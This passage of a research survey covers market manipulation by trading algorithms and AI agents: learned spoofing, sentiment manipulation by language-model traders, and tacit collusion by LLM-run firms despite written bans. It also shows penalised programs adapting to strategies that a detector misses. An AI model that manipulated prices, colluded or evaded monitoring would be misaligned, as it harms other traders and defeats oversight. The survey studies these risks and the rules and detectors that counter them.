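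Markets recovered faster if they had more traders or if their question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site. Those with a matching Metaculus question lost 47% of the distortion in a week, compared with 23% for the others, although the difference is only weakly significant. An operator could therefore make prices harder to distort by displaying independent forecasts beside them.

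These markets were small, averaging 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than about $2 to move. In a follow-up with 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, they moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72, and again found that part of the effect lasted. Neither experiment contradicts Hanson and Oprea, whose traders know that a manipulator may be present. Manifold users had little reason to suspect one and could make little money from doing research.

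Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, found in an experiment that managers made too little use of market prices when they thought someone might be manipulating them. As a result, the managers chose worse policies, even when nobody had interfered.

### Causing the event instead

A trader can also manipulate the outcome instead of the price. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a company releases a product by the end of June, and the market puts the chance at 90%. A manager at the company buys 10,000 contracts on the opposite result at 10 cents each, then delays the release by a day so that it misses the deadline. The manager makes $9,000. The market's final price is accurate, because the product was late.

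Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) studied traders who manipulated Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts. These traders also produced the result they had bet on, in their case by trading Bitcoin. Averaging the settlement price over 60 seconds helped because it made the result more expensive to produce, but no formula can do the same for a product launch that one person controls.

Deepening the market, the usual defence against distorted prices, can make this problem worse, because the manager could buy many more contracts before the price moved and earn more from the same delay. Position limits would help, as would a ban on trading by people who can decide the outcome. The simplest rule is not to offer contracts on events that one participant can easily cause.

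### What "unprofitable" means to someone with another goal

Even if a rule makes manipulation unprofitable, someone with goals outside the market can still distort the price if they accept a loss, which may be very small. In Rasooly and Rozzi's follow-up, a typical outlay of $15.72 would buy about 30 contracts at around 52 cents each. If the fair price was 50 cents, the expected loss was about 60 cents, and the distortion could last for days.

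The profit condition still applies to people with a goal outside the market, if the value they place on that goal counts as part of their stake. Someone willing to pay $10,000 to raise a price by one cent will push it as far as a trader who holds a million contracts. Higher costs will make the push smaller, and giving the affected price a low enough weight in the settlement price will stop it if they care about the settlement price. But a position limit does nothing, because they have no position to limit, and the operator cannot look up how much a political campaign, or an AI agent with a goal outside the market, would be willing to lose.

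## Trading algorithms that learn to manipulate, and attempts to correct them

A program can learn to manipulate a market even if its only goal is profit and nobody has told it how. A program trained by reinforcement learning develops its own strategy by trying actions and favouring those that earn a reward. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) reports simulations in which such programs colluded and even manipulated prices.

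### How a program learns a trading strategy

In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the program keeps an estimate of the total future profit from each action in each situation. After every action, it adjusts the estimate to fit what happened.

Suppose the program owns shares. It can sell them now for a $5 profit, or first place a large bid slightly below the market price. The bid costs $1 in fees and earns nothing by itself. But when the program happens to try it, other traders see the apparent demand and raise their own bids, and the program sells its shares for a $50 profit. It now estimates that selling while a large bid is waiting is worth $50. The next time it places the bid, it pays $1 to reach a situation it values at $50, so its estimate for placing the bid rises to $49. After enough trials, it places the bid every time, sells its shares, and cancels the bid.

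This is spoofing, although the program has no concept of a false order. Deep reinforcement learning works similarly but replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which can handle far more situations.

Designers often adjust a trading program's reward to account for risk. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a common formula that divides each return by the market's volatility, so that the program takes smaller positions when prices swing widely. But the formula still counts profit from manipulation the same as any other profit.

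*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* tests a program in a market where a trade's price impact grows much more slowly than its size, the flaw behind the nine-unit round trip described earlier. The program had 21 steps to trade and had to finish with no shares. Its only inputs were the time, the price and its own holdings. After 500 practice rounds, it bought for 20 steps and sold everything in the last one.

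With moderate volatility, the program made a small but statistically significant profit, about a fifth of the average profit of the best strategy the researchers could calculate with full knowledge of the market. A conventional method that knew the correct formula for price impact, but had to estimate its parameters from 500 sample orders, lost money. With 5,000, it made a fifth of the program's profit. When volatility was high, random price movements were much larger than the gains, and no method made a significant profit.

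A weakness of the experiment is that the reward counted the money the program spent on shares as income instead of a cost, which by itself favours buying for as long as possible. When the researchers reversed the sign, the program sold first and bought back at the end, which is equally profitable in this market. Some of the pattern may therefore come from how they wrote the reward rather than from a search for profit. They conclude that a learning program can find manipulation only where the market already allows it.

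### Losing on the trades and gaining on the contracts

A trading program may find more ways to profit from manipulation if it has a stake outside the market it trades in. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market in which one trader holds contracts tied to a benchmark that depends on trades in that market. Many other traders have no stake in the benchmark and follow simple "zero intelligence" strategies. The trader with the contracts uses either a strategy of this kind or one learned through deep reinforcement learning.

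The manipulator did worse on its trades but gained significantly on its contracts. SEBI alleges the same pattern against Jane Street.

Shearer and Rauterberg also found that manipulation increased the total gains of everyone trading in the market, but that total excludes losses to people who don't trade there. Suppose the traders' combined gains from trading fall from $1,000 to $900, while the manipulator makes $300 on its contracts. The traders now have $1,200 between them. But whoever holds the other side of those contracts, who may never trade in this market, has lost $300, so everyone together has only $900. An operator who looks only at its own traders could miss the harm completely.

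### How harmless orders add up to manipulation

García Arenas, with Álvaro Cartea and Patrick Chang, asks when a market maker's algorithm would learn to distort an order book. The market maker in their model posts ordinary buy and sell orders at the best prices. Its algorithm maximises expected wealth minus a penalty for the risk of holding too many shares. The algorithm chooses orders based on how many shares the market maker holds and whether the book has more shares on the buy side, more on the sell side, or roughly equal numbers on both.

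None of the available actions is manipulative by itself. But in data from Nasdaq, the US stock exchange, a sell order is most likely to trade when the order book is full of buy orders. A market maker that wants to sell can therefore improve its chances by also posting a large bid.

For example, suppose a sale would earn $10 and has a 20% chance of going through in the next few seconds. Posting a large bid raises the chance to 40%, which increases the expected gain by $2, from $2 to $4. But there is a 5% chance that somebody sells to the large bid, leaving the market maker with even more shares. If the algorithm's reward includes a $60 penalty for that outcome, the expected loss is $3 and the bid is not worthwhile. If the penalty is $20, the expected loss is $1 and the algorithm will learn to post the bid.

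This is why the model predicts more frequent manipulation when a market maker tolerates more inventory risk. A firm could reduce manipulation by increasing the penalty for holding shares, without having to identify false orders. But honest market making also involves holding shares, so a higher penalty would probably make the firm less willing to trade with anyone.

The result applies to any learning algorithm that finds the best strategy of this form. The algorithm manipulates because it succeeds at its task, so a better algorithm with the same objective would also manipulate. García Arenas and his co-authors checked their conditions against order data for Nasdaq shares including Apple and Tesla, and concluded that algorithms would learn to manipulate the order book. They calculated this without testing an algorithm on Nasdaq, and their conclusion assumes that other traders would keep reacting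 to the order book as they did in the data.

### Training a program not to spoof

If a trading algorithm manipulates because of its objective, the obvious way to fix the algorithm itself is to change that objective. *Learning Not to Spoof*, by the computer scientist David Byrd, tries this in a simulated market with about 1,000 other traders. Ten of them were vulnerable to spoofing because they used the order book to predict prices.

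Byrd first needed a way to recognise spoofing. He wrote a program that spoofed, recorded its orders along with everyone else's, and trained a neural network to tell them apart. The network takes a trader's last 20 actions and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The only inputs it needs are whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. It misclassified 37 of about 520,000 test sequences.

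He then let a Q-learning program trade for profit. It could buy at once, bid slightly below the market, refresh or cancel its bids, sell, or do nothing. After ten simulated days of practice, it had learned to spoof. Byrd tried two corrections:

- **Changing the reward.** The program's profit on a trade counts for less if its recent actions look like spoofing. With a score of 0.8, a profit of $1,000 counts as $200.
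- **Changing the choice of action.** Before each move, the detector scores how every possible action would look after the program's recent ones. The program becomes less likely to choose those with high scores.

He also tested a restricted program that could only buy at once, sell or do nothing. The table shows average daily results.

| Trading program | Spoofing score | Its profit | Result for traders who use the order book |
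|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, written by hand | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Learning, restricted actions | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Spoofing, written by hand | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learning, no correction | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Learning, changed reward | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
| Learning, changed choices | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Both corrections cut the spoofing score by about 90% or more and reduced the harm to other traders by almost as much. The program's owner gave up about two-thirds of the profit but avoided the rare, very large losses that the uncorrected program suffered, probably when someone accepted its false orders. A firm can apply either method without the exchange's help because it has a full record of its own program's orders.

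Byrd concludes that the corrected programs made a good profit without learning to spoof. The last column of the table makes this doubtful. Traders who used the order book lost about 50 times as much to the corrected programs as to the honest ones, and more than half as much as they lost to the program Byrd wrote to spoof. The corrected programs also earned about 40 times as much as the honest ones. Some of this may come from legitimate use of a wider range of orders. But they may also have found a way to mislead other traders that the detector did not recognise. Byrd notes that the method can prevent only behaviour that the detector recognises.

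The changed reward gives the program a reason to look for such a strategy. Applying the formula to the daily averages roughly values the original spoofing strategy at about $15,100 a day, the strategy that the program learned instead at about $18,500, and the restricted program's honest strategy at only $405. Penalising the patterns that a detector recognises can lead strategies to adapt, which makes them somewhat less effective.

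The detector also had an easy task, because all the spoofing in its training data came from variations on one strategy. Byrd recommends using several detectors together, which would leave fewer gaps. Restricting the program's actions is more reliable, since a program that cannot place waiting orders cannot spoof. But it also cannot act as a market maker, and in this simulation it earned about a fiftieth as much as the corrected programs. A firm that adopted this restriction voluntarily would leave the profits from spoofing to its competitors.

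### When a trading program can also write

Trading programs that use language models can mislead people with words as well as orders. In a pump-and-dump scheme, for example, someone praises a share they own, then sells it after other buyers have pushed up the price. Byrd (2025) tested whether a trading program would learn to do something similar in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*.

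The program chose how many shares to buy or sell and set the mood of a social media post about the share, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model then wrote the post. A second trading program read a sample of posts about once a minute, buying when it judged them positive and selling when it judged them negative. The simulation replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight companies and one fund over five days.

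Byrd gave the first program only the goal of maximising its reward, with no description of what its two controls did. The first program's average profit rose from about $530 to $800 per session when its posts reached the second program, and it made more money in seven of the nine securities. The second program's average loss grew by 14%.

These results are weaker than they look. Byrd measured them on the same data the program had trained on, and profits often varied by thousands of dollars between runs. The second program lost only about $2 more per session, so most of the first program's extra $270 must have come from the replayed orders, whose senders could not react. The second program also could not learn to ignore the posts. Byrd suggests replacing it with one that can, to see how much manipulation it would take before the program ignored them.

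Instructing the language model to be honest might not be enough to correct this system. The model writes in the mood it receives. Only the trading program has information about what it owns, and it cannot interpret the posts. Byrd proposes training the system to control the timing and content of its posts, but leaves this for future work.

### Why intent is hard to apply

US law defines spoofing as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US futures regulator, says in its guidance that reckless trading does not count. *Learning Not to Spoof* points out that a program that learns to spoof by accident may therefore not break this rule. A firm can easily deploy such a program without anyone at the firm intending to spoof, which could hardly happen with a human trader.

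The problem extends beyond spoofing. WKAR (2025), a public radio station, reported in a story about colluding trading programs that the crimes of collusion and market manipulation have historically required human intent. Investigators can sometimes prove intent from what people write, such as the Barclays trader's request for a high LIBOR rate. But a learning program's only written instruction may be to maximise profit, which is also the aim of most honest traders.

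Examining the program may not help much either. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises the work of the legal scholar Tom Lin, who calls AI a "black box" and warns of threats to markets that are "too opaque to understand".

One alternative is to judge behaviour by its effects. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation already covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, even if the trader did not mean to mislead. Traders have a defence if they had legitimate reasons and followed accepted market practice. Fabre and Challet's study of Coinbase suggests that honest orders can have the same effect as false ones, so regulators need such a defence. But it also brings back the question of why a program placed an order, which a test of effects was supposed to avoid.

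García Arenas's model suggests a way to identify spoofing without having to establish a person's intent. An order counts as spoofing if the market maker would be better off, by the algorithm's own objective, if the order did not trade. With a simple Q-learning program, an investigator could compare the program's estimates of future profit with and without the trade. This test is close to the legal idea of wanting to cancel an order. However, it would be harder to apply to a large neural network, and a regulator would need access to the program.

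Other proposals place duties on firms before their programs start trading. EU rules require firms to test that their algorithms do not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. In the United States, developers of trading algorithms must register as securities traders, which makes them subject to regulators' rules. Byrd suggests that regulators could also recommend or require detectors like his during training. A regulator could penalise a firm for failing to carry out a required test without proving that anyone intended to manipulate the market.

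The conditions that García Arenas and his co-authors derived could be part of such a test. A firm could use market data to calculate whether manipulation would be the best strategy under its algorithm's objective and, if so, change the objective before the algorithm traded with real money. However, Aldridge and colleagues note that programs that keep adapting are hard to validate by traditional methods. A program that passes the test may learn to manipulate later, when market conditions change or it has explored more.

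## Changing the rules that learning algorithms face

Byrd tried to stop a program from spoofing by changing how it learned, and left the market as it was. Other researchers keep the learning method fixed and change the market's rules to see whether the programs learn to behave differently.

Most of these experiments study collusion, not manipulation. Programs collude when they keep prices at a level that benefits them all at someone else's expense, for example by bidding low in an auction or charging high prices in online shops. They can learn to do this without exchanging messages, which economists call tacit collusion.

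In both collusion and manipulation, a program designed only to maximize profit learns a harmful strategy because the rules reward it. The collusion experiments are therefore useful evidence on whether new rules change what such programs learn. The remedies for collusion carry over less well. Colluders depend on each other, so a rule can break up collusion by rewarding the first one to defect, but this doesn't work against a manipulator who acts alone.

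### Why programs bid low in one auction and high in another

Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, had two Q-learning programs bid against each other a million times for an item worth $1 to each. The programs could bid from 5 to 95 cents in 5-cent steps. After each auction, a program learned only whether it had won and what it had earned, and updated its estimate of that bid's value. It kept no record of earlier auctions, so it could not follow a plan such as punishing a rival for bidding too much.

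The researchers ran the experiment 1,000 times with each of two auction formats. In second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid, both programs ended up bidding 95 cents, the most they could. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays their own bid, the seller's average revenue was 24 cents. Standard theory for a single auction predicts 95 cents in both formats.

Suppose both programs bid 30 cents in a first-price auction. Each wins half the time and makes 70 cents when it wins, or 35 cents on average. Low bids can then survive as follows:

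1. One program happens to try 35 cents. It now wins every auction and makes 65 cents each time.
2. The other program earns nothing at 30 cents, tries other bids, and eventually settles on 35 cents too.
3. Each program again wins half the time, but now averages only 32.5 cents. Its estimate for a bid of 30 cents dates from when that bid earned more.
4. The programs go back to trying lower bids. If they do so at about the same time, they return to 30 cents or less.

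In a second-price auction, a program that outbids a rival's 30-cent bid pays 30 cents whether it bids 35 or 95. It has no reason to keep its bid just above the rival's, so when the rival catches up, their bids are likely to meet at a much higher price.

Banchio and Skrzypacz also tested other explanations. The programs still bid competitively when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, weighted heavily towards the loser's. No bid is always best in that format, so second-price auctions probably don't produce competitive bids just because honest bidding is always at least as good as any other bid there and so might be easier to learn. Programs that started at 40 cents still climbed back to high bids in the second-price auction and stayed low in the first-price one. But programs pushed to explore low bids tended to settle on low bids in both auctions, which supports the explanation above.

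The seller can also change what bidders learn after each auction. If the seller announces the winning bid, a program can work out what every possible bid would have earned. In the example, once the rival bids 35 cents, the program can calculate that a bid of 30 would have earned nothing, so it stops going back to 30. With this feedback, the programs in the first-price auction settled at about 90 cents. When Google switched an online advertising auction from second-price to first-price in 2019, it introduced similar feedback by telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won.

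This remedy works only if the programs use the information as the researchers intended. Banchio and Skrzypacz also had to change the learning rule so that a program updated its estimates for all bids at once. They warn that programs that remember recent bids might use the same information to collude, for example by taking turns to win. Information can also hurt the other side of a market in other ways. In simulations by Hickok (2024), a platform drew on its own demand data to recommend prices to sellers that used pricing algorithms. Consumer surplus, the amount by which buyers value their purchases above what they pay, fell by 31%.

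A third bidder made collusion harder to sustain in the first-price auction, but collusion returned when the programs put more weight on future profits. A minimum price of 20 cents mostly just ruled out the lowest bids.

### A different learning method can reverse the result

*Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, a 2023 study of auctions with learning agents, describes the result as evidence from specific versions of Q-learning, with both bidders using the same version. Other learning methods can lead to a different ranking of the two formats.

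Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024), in *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, consider "no-regret" programs, which in the long run do about as well as if they had always made the best single bid. Earlier research they cite found that such programs reach some degree of tacit collusion in second-price auctions. In first-price auctions, a common type of no-regret program can settle only on the competitive price. Banchio and Skrzypacz found the opposite, although the comparison is not exact because their two bidders valued the item equally.

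Honest bidding in a second-price auction is only weakly dominant. Suppose one bidder values an item at $1 and another values it at 50 cents. If the first bids above 50 cents, the second earns nothing whether it bids 50 cents or 10, so its program gets no feedback favoring the honest bid. When it bids 10 cents, the winner pays only 10 cents. An auctioneer choosing a format to prevent collusion therefore has to know how the bidders' programs learn.

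Kolumbus and colleagues also consider programs that can pay each other outside the auction. In the second-price case, the owner of the first program can have it pay the rival a tiny amount whenever the rival bids zero. The owner also commits the program to a huge payment if it bids anything other than $1, which ensures that it bids $1. The rival cannot profit by outbidding $1, so it learns to bid zero and collect the payment, and the seller's revenue falls to zero.

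In the first-price auction, the first bidder does best by paying the rival half of what the rival thinks the item is worth, or 25 cents, each time the rival bids zero. Neither program then bids more than 25 cents, so the seller receives at most half of the 50 cents it would otherwise get. The first bidder's average profit rises from 50 to about 56 cents, and the rival's from nothing to 25 cents. These payments are another kind of outside stake, and they defeat both formats because the auctioneer controls only what happens inside the auction.

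### Steering customers to sellers that cut prices

An online shopping platform can change what its sellers' programs learn by deciding which products customers see. In *Platform Design when Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) tested two such rules. Under the simple rule, the platform shows customers only the cheapest seller. Under the dynamic rule, the seller that won the customers in the last round keeps them unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set amount.

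Suppose two sellers each have costs of $1 per item, charge $1.90 and share the customers. One cuts its price to $1.60. Under the simple rule, it wins all the customers, but its rival can take them back by charging $1.59. Under a dynamic rule that gives the first seller a 30-cent advantage, the rival has to charge less than $1.30 to take them back, which leaves it less than 30 cents of profit per item. The dynamic rule therefore makes it more rewarding to cut prices first and more expensive for the rival to retaliate.

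Both rules reduce choice, which matters more to customers when products differ. To measure the overall effect, Johnson and colleagues simulated two sellers using Q-learning programs that remembered both prices from the previous round. Without steering, the programs charged $1.68 when the products differed more, compared with a competitive price of $1.47, and $1.74 when they were similar, compared with $1.10. The table shows the results with steering. For the dynamic rule, it uses the most effective share of customers to steer, which was 96% or 99%.

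| Products | Rule | Change in price | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| More different | Simple | −7% | −7% |
| More different | Dynamic | −18% | +25% |
| More similar | Simple | −8% | +35% |
| More similar | Dynamic | −14% | +75% |

The results depended on how the programs learned. Johnson and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, with the platform steering 70% of customers. The dynamic rule benefited consumers in about two-thirds of the combinations when products differed more and in about 80% when they were similar, compared with about 14% and 82% for the simple rule. With three sellers and products that differed more, the dynamic rule benefited consumers in almost every combination and the simple rule in none.

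According to their theory, a large enough advantage should make collusion impossible, however much sellers care about future profits. With the programs, however, increasing the advantage beyond a certain point reduced the benefit to consumers, and steering every customer to the seller with the advantage made it fall sharply. A seller without the advantage could then change its price across a wide range and still attract nobody, so its program learned nothing from cutting prices.

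The dynamic rule worked better when the programs could also see which seller had the advantage. Consumer surplus then rose by up to 50% when products were more differentiated, compared with 25% without that information. The better-informed programs were better at finding the price cuts that the rule rewarded, so more capable agents don't always undermine a rule.

The published version, *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023), concludes that the platform may have to consider sellers' past behaviour and treat them unequally to achieve these gains. Such rules stop the pricing programs from taking turns at winning customers and splitting the profits. The drawback is that a new seller with lower costs has to undercut the existing one by more than the advantage the rules give that seller before customers see the new seller's product.

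The platform may not want lower prices either. In these simulations, its revenue per customer fell, so it would gain only if lower prices attracted more customers. With two similar products and the dynamic rule, the platform's revenue would hold steady if each 1% rise in consumer surplus brought in about 0.3% more customers. If the products were less similar, it would take 2%. In *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces*, Courthoud (2021) studies a platform that uses its own learning program to decide which products to promote. The effect on collusion depends on whether the platform's fees align its interests more closely with those of consumers or sellers.

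### Enforced rules compared with written instructions

The most direct comparison between changing the rules and trying to correct the agents comes from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026). In its experiments, two language models ran competing firms that each made the same two products. Each round, the models set how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose, a setting known as Cournot competition. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They had access to the results of the last 30 rounds and could keep notes, but could not send each other messages.

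The experiment builds on an earlier one in which the price of each product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit produced. Suppose one firm can make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, and the other has the opposite costs. If they compete, each makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both prices are about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, prices rise to $70 and profits to $1,800. Either firm could then earn another $200 by making 20 units of its rival's product, but this would cost the rival $600 and might end the arrangement.

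Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No intervention.** The models simply tried to maximise profit.
- **A written ban.** The prompt prohibited coordinating output, restricting it to raise prices, and specialising in some products while leaving others to the rival. It warned that someone might be monitoring the firms, but there were no penalties.
- **Enforced rules.** A separate program, which did not use a language model, checked the firms' output for signs of collusion. It issued warnings, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and in serious cases suspended a firm. Each round, the firms received notices about their status and how to improve it.

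The researchers ran each condition 90 times, 15 times for each of six pairs of models. They rated collusion from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe), based on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more a single firm dominated each product, than under competition. The division of products in the example above would score 4. The table shows the average scores.

| Models running the two firms | No intervention | Written ban | Enforced rules |
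|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast, both firms | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| GPT-5 Mini, both firms | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, both firms | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | 3.47 | 1.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | 3.20 | 1.93 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 2.73 | 1.60 |
| All pairs | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

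The enforced rules reduced collusion for all six pairs. The written ban had no reliable effect, and two copies of GPT-5 Mini colluded more under the ban than without it.

The threat of fines alone did not stop the firms from breaking the rules. The enforcement program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In the example, a colluding firm earns $356 more per round than a competing one, and a 35% fine on its profit is $630. Collusion would still be profitable if the firm expected a fine in fewer than about 56% of rounds. At the highest fine rate, this threshold falls to about 20%. Fines can work well here because the enforcement program has data on everything the firms produce and does not have to prove intent, which is rarely true of a real regulator.

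The scores may also overstate the improvement, because the enforcement program checked for the same specialisation and dominance that the scores measure. Suppose each firm in the example made 30 units of both products. Prices would still be $70, and each firm would earn $1,500, more than under competition. But neither firm would specialise or dominate, so the score would be 0, though one of the program's other checks, for output that stays too similar, might detect this. Total profits fell by 16% under the enforced rules, but part of that was fines.

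The comparison also favours the enforced rules in two ways. The notices included an instruction to "diversify across commodities" and a progress report every round, while the written ban never changed. A version with the notices but no fines would show how much of the effect came from the fines. The researchers also tried several versions of the enforced rules in pilot runs before choosing one for the main experiment, but used only one wording of the ban.

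The ban is also only one kind of agent-level alignment. The experiment did not test models that developers had trained not to collude, so the weakness of a short instruction does not show that training would be weak too. The models were also small and fast, and a more capable one might follow the ban more faithfully or find ways around the enforcement program.

Other evidence suggests that instructions are weak. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Riemer, Tosato and colleagues (2026) that language models with reasoning abilities colluded tacitly in pricing games even when instructed not to. The title of Riemer and colleagues' paper states their conclusion: *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements for Making Market Decisions*. Certification selects which agents may take part, so it is another form of agent-level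 alignment. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues would instead leave the agents unchanged and change what collusion earns.

### The same market with different agents

Auction format affects collusion through how programs search for good bids, so a program that searches differently can reverse the result. A fine should be more robust because it changes the profit from an action, which gives any profit-seeking agent a reason to respond. But even a rule that changes profits may work for one kind of agent and not another. Chen and colleagues tested this by running the same simulated market with simple programmed agents and with Claude models.

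People in the simulation bet on whether up to 60 datasets would be released within 12 days. Twenty people traded through agents, ten of which were strong and ten weak. Another ten people traded slowly, using only their own private information. In continuous trading, the agents acted before the slow traders at each step. Batch trading removed this advantage.

With the programmed agents, batch trading turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into an average gain of 9.2. It also raised the market's overall score from 2.53 to 4.69. This score rises when prices are accurate and falls when contracts are settled wrongly. These figures are averages over 40 simulated worlds that the researchers had not used to tune the rules.

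When Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read the news and made the forecasts, batch trading again improved the market score, by 1.09 on average and in all six worlds tested. But it no longer protected the slow traders, whose average result fell by 0.83. Chen and colleagues explain that the Claude models made more moderate forecasts than the programmed agents. The models therefore pushed prices less far before the slow traders could act, so there was less harm for batching to prevent.

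With only six worlds, the small loss to slow traders is uncertain. Each model read the news and gave its forecasts once, and the researchers used the same forecasts under both rules, so the models did not learn to trade under either one. The experiment therefore shows that the effect of a rule can depend on what agents believe, but not how Claude models would adapt to batch trading if they could choose their own strategies.

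A second experiment changed how the market paid for information. A monitoring program searched for evidence about the datasets. Traders used this evidence to forecast, and reviewers used it to settle the contracts. When the market paid for each report, the program earned more by repeating old evidence in new reports, and reviewers spent their limited time on the copies. They wrongly settled 2.22 contracts per simulated world, compared with 0.80 when the market paid only for new evidence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this result follows largely from how they built the simulation.

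Better traders would not solve this problem, because the harm comes from what the market pays the monitoring program to do. The weak programmed agents counted each copy as new evidence, but the Claude models did not, and their forecasts were almost as accurate with the copies as without them. Reviewers would still have to process the copies. Chen and colleagues did not use a language model as the monitor, so they did not test whether one would flood the market with copies or whether telling it not to would stop it.

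The payment rule also affected how much clients gained from a better agent. When the market paid for new evidence, clients of Claude Sonnet earned 12.5 more on average than clients of the weaker Claude Haiku. When it paid per report, the gap was 2.9 and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers could not identify the cause.

They also found it hard to predict how rules would interact. Before running the simulation, they recorded a prediction that designing evidence-gathering and contract review together would help a market more when evidence was more useful for settlement. Instead, the advantage shrank from 3.0 points to slightly below zero as evidence became more useful. Designing all the rules together still raised the market score from 2.62 to 4.69, but mainly because it led to batch trading, whose benefit depended on the market having slow traders.

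## When to change the rules and when to change the agent

Operators usually can't inspect every agent and correct the bad ones. If they could, they would have little reason to burden everyone else with new rules, so the case for rules begins with why they can't.

### Why vetting every agent is hard

A market operator rarely knows what an agent is aiming at. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) compares anyone who delegates work to AI agents with an employer who cannot watch the staff. A language model acts on documents and messages that its supervisor has not read. Its internal calculations are hard to interpret, and its written reasoning may not match what led to its decision. Delegation is pointless if checking everything takes longer than doing the task. A market operator knows even less than such a supervisor, because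 the agents belong to other firms.

Agents are also numerous and easy to replace. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) points out that owners can copy agents, replace them or run them under new identities, which weakens reputations and makes sanctions harder to enforce. If an exchange bans one account, the same program may return through another.

Finally, one manipulator can distort a price that everyone uses. Suppose 200 agents trade in a market, and each independently has a 1% chance of being badly aligned, meaning that it would manipulate the price if it could. The chance that at least one is badly aligned is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Vetting would have to cut the risk for each agent to about 1 in 4,000 to bring that chance below 5%.

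But the agents are unlikely to be independent. Törnberg notes that nominally separate agents may share models, training data and systematic errors. The table shows what happens if each underlying model has a 1% chance of a flaw that affects every agent built on it.

| Models behind the 200 agents | Chance of at least one bad agent | Bad agents for each flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 1 |
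| 10, with 20 agents each | 10% | 20 |
| 1 | 1% | 200 |

The average number of bad agents is two in every row. Shared models make vetting easier, since testing one model covers many agents, but a flaw the test misses does much more damage. Real markets probably fall between these cases, because agents built on the same model can have different instructions and information.

A rule that would stop each agent alone can also fail when agents share a model. In the earlier example where the manipulator's purchases counted for a fifth of the settlement price, manipulation was unprofitable for anyone with fewer than 15 million contracts. Two copies of an agent with 10 million contracts each would pass that threshold if they acted together. The operator therefore needs to know which agents run on the same model as well as what each one holds.

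### Arguments for relying on rules

Inverso and colleagues treat market rules as a layer of alignment beneath the agents' own objectives. They want designers to write these rules as formal models, which make it possible to reason about every sequence of orders the rules allow, rather than only those run in a simulation.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues propose a public "governance graph" in a theoretical companion to their collusion experiment. The graph lists each standing an agent can have, such as fined or suspended, and what moves an agent from one standing to another. The enforcement program uses only agents' actions and messages, so the same rules can govern a simple program and a language model. The researchers contrast this with training and instructions, which specify what an agent should do but attach no formal penalty, but they present their framework as a complement to training.

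The central condition is that the penalty exceeds the most an agent could gain by breaking the rules. Each agent then does best by complying, as long as the others comply too. This assumes that the program detects every violation. The condition also covers only agents who break the rules alone, so a group might still profit by breaking them together.

Enforcers need incentives too. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a "solver" that answers questions and an "auditor" that decides whether to challenge the answers. The paper builds on economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment.

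Suppose the solver gains 2 points from a persuasive wrong answer but loses 10 if the auditor challenges it. The solver stops gaining from cheating once the auditor challenges 20% of answers. The auditor loses 1 point for every challenge, then earns 10 if the answer was wrong or loses another 5 if it was honest. When 60% of answers are honest, the auditor breaks even on a challenge, so it has no reason to challenge more often. The model is therefore in balance when 60% of answers are honest and the auditor challenges 20% of them all.

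Doubling the solver's penalty to 20 points leaves its honesty at 60% in equilibrium, because the auditor's rewards have not changed. The auditor now needs to challenge only 10% of answers to make cheating unprofitable. Doubling the auditor's reward for catching a wrong answer would raise honesty to 76%. An exchange that increases its fines could face the same problem if its surveillance staff respond by checking less.

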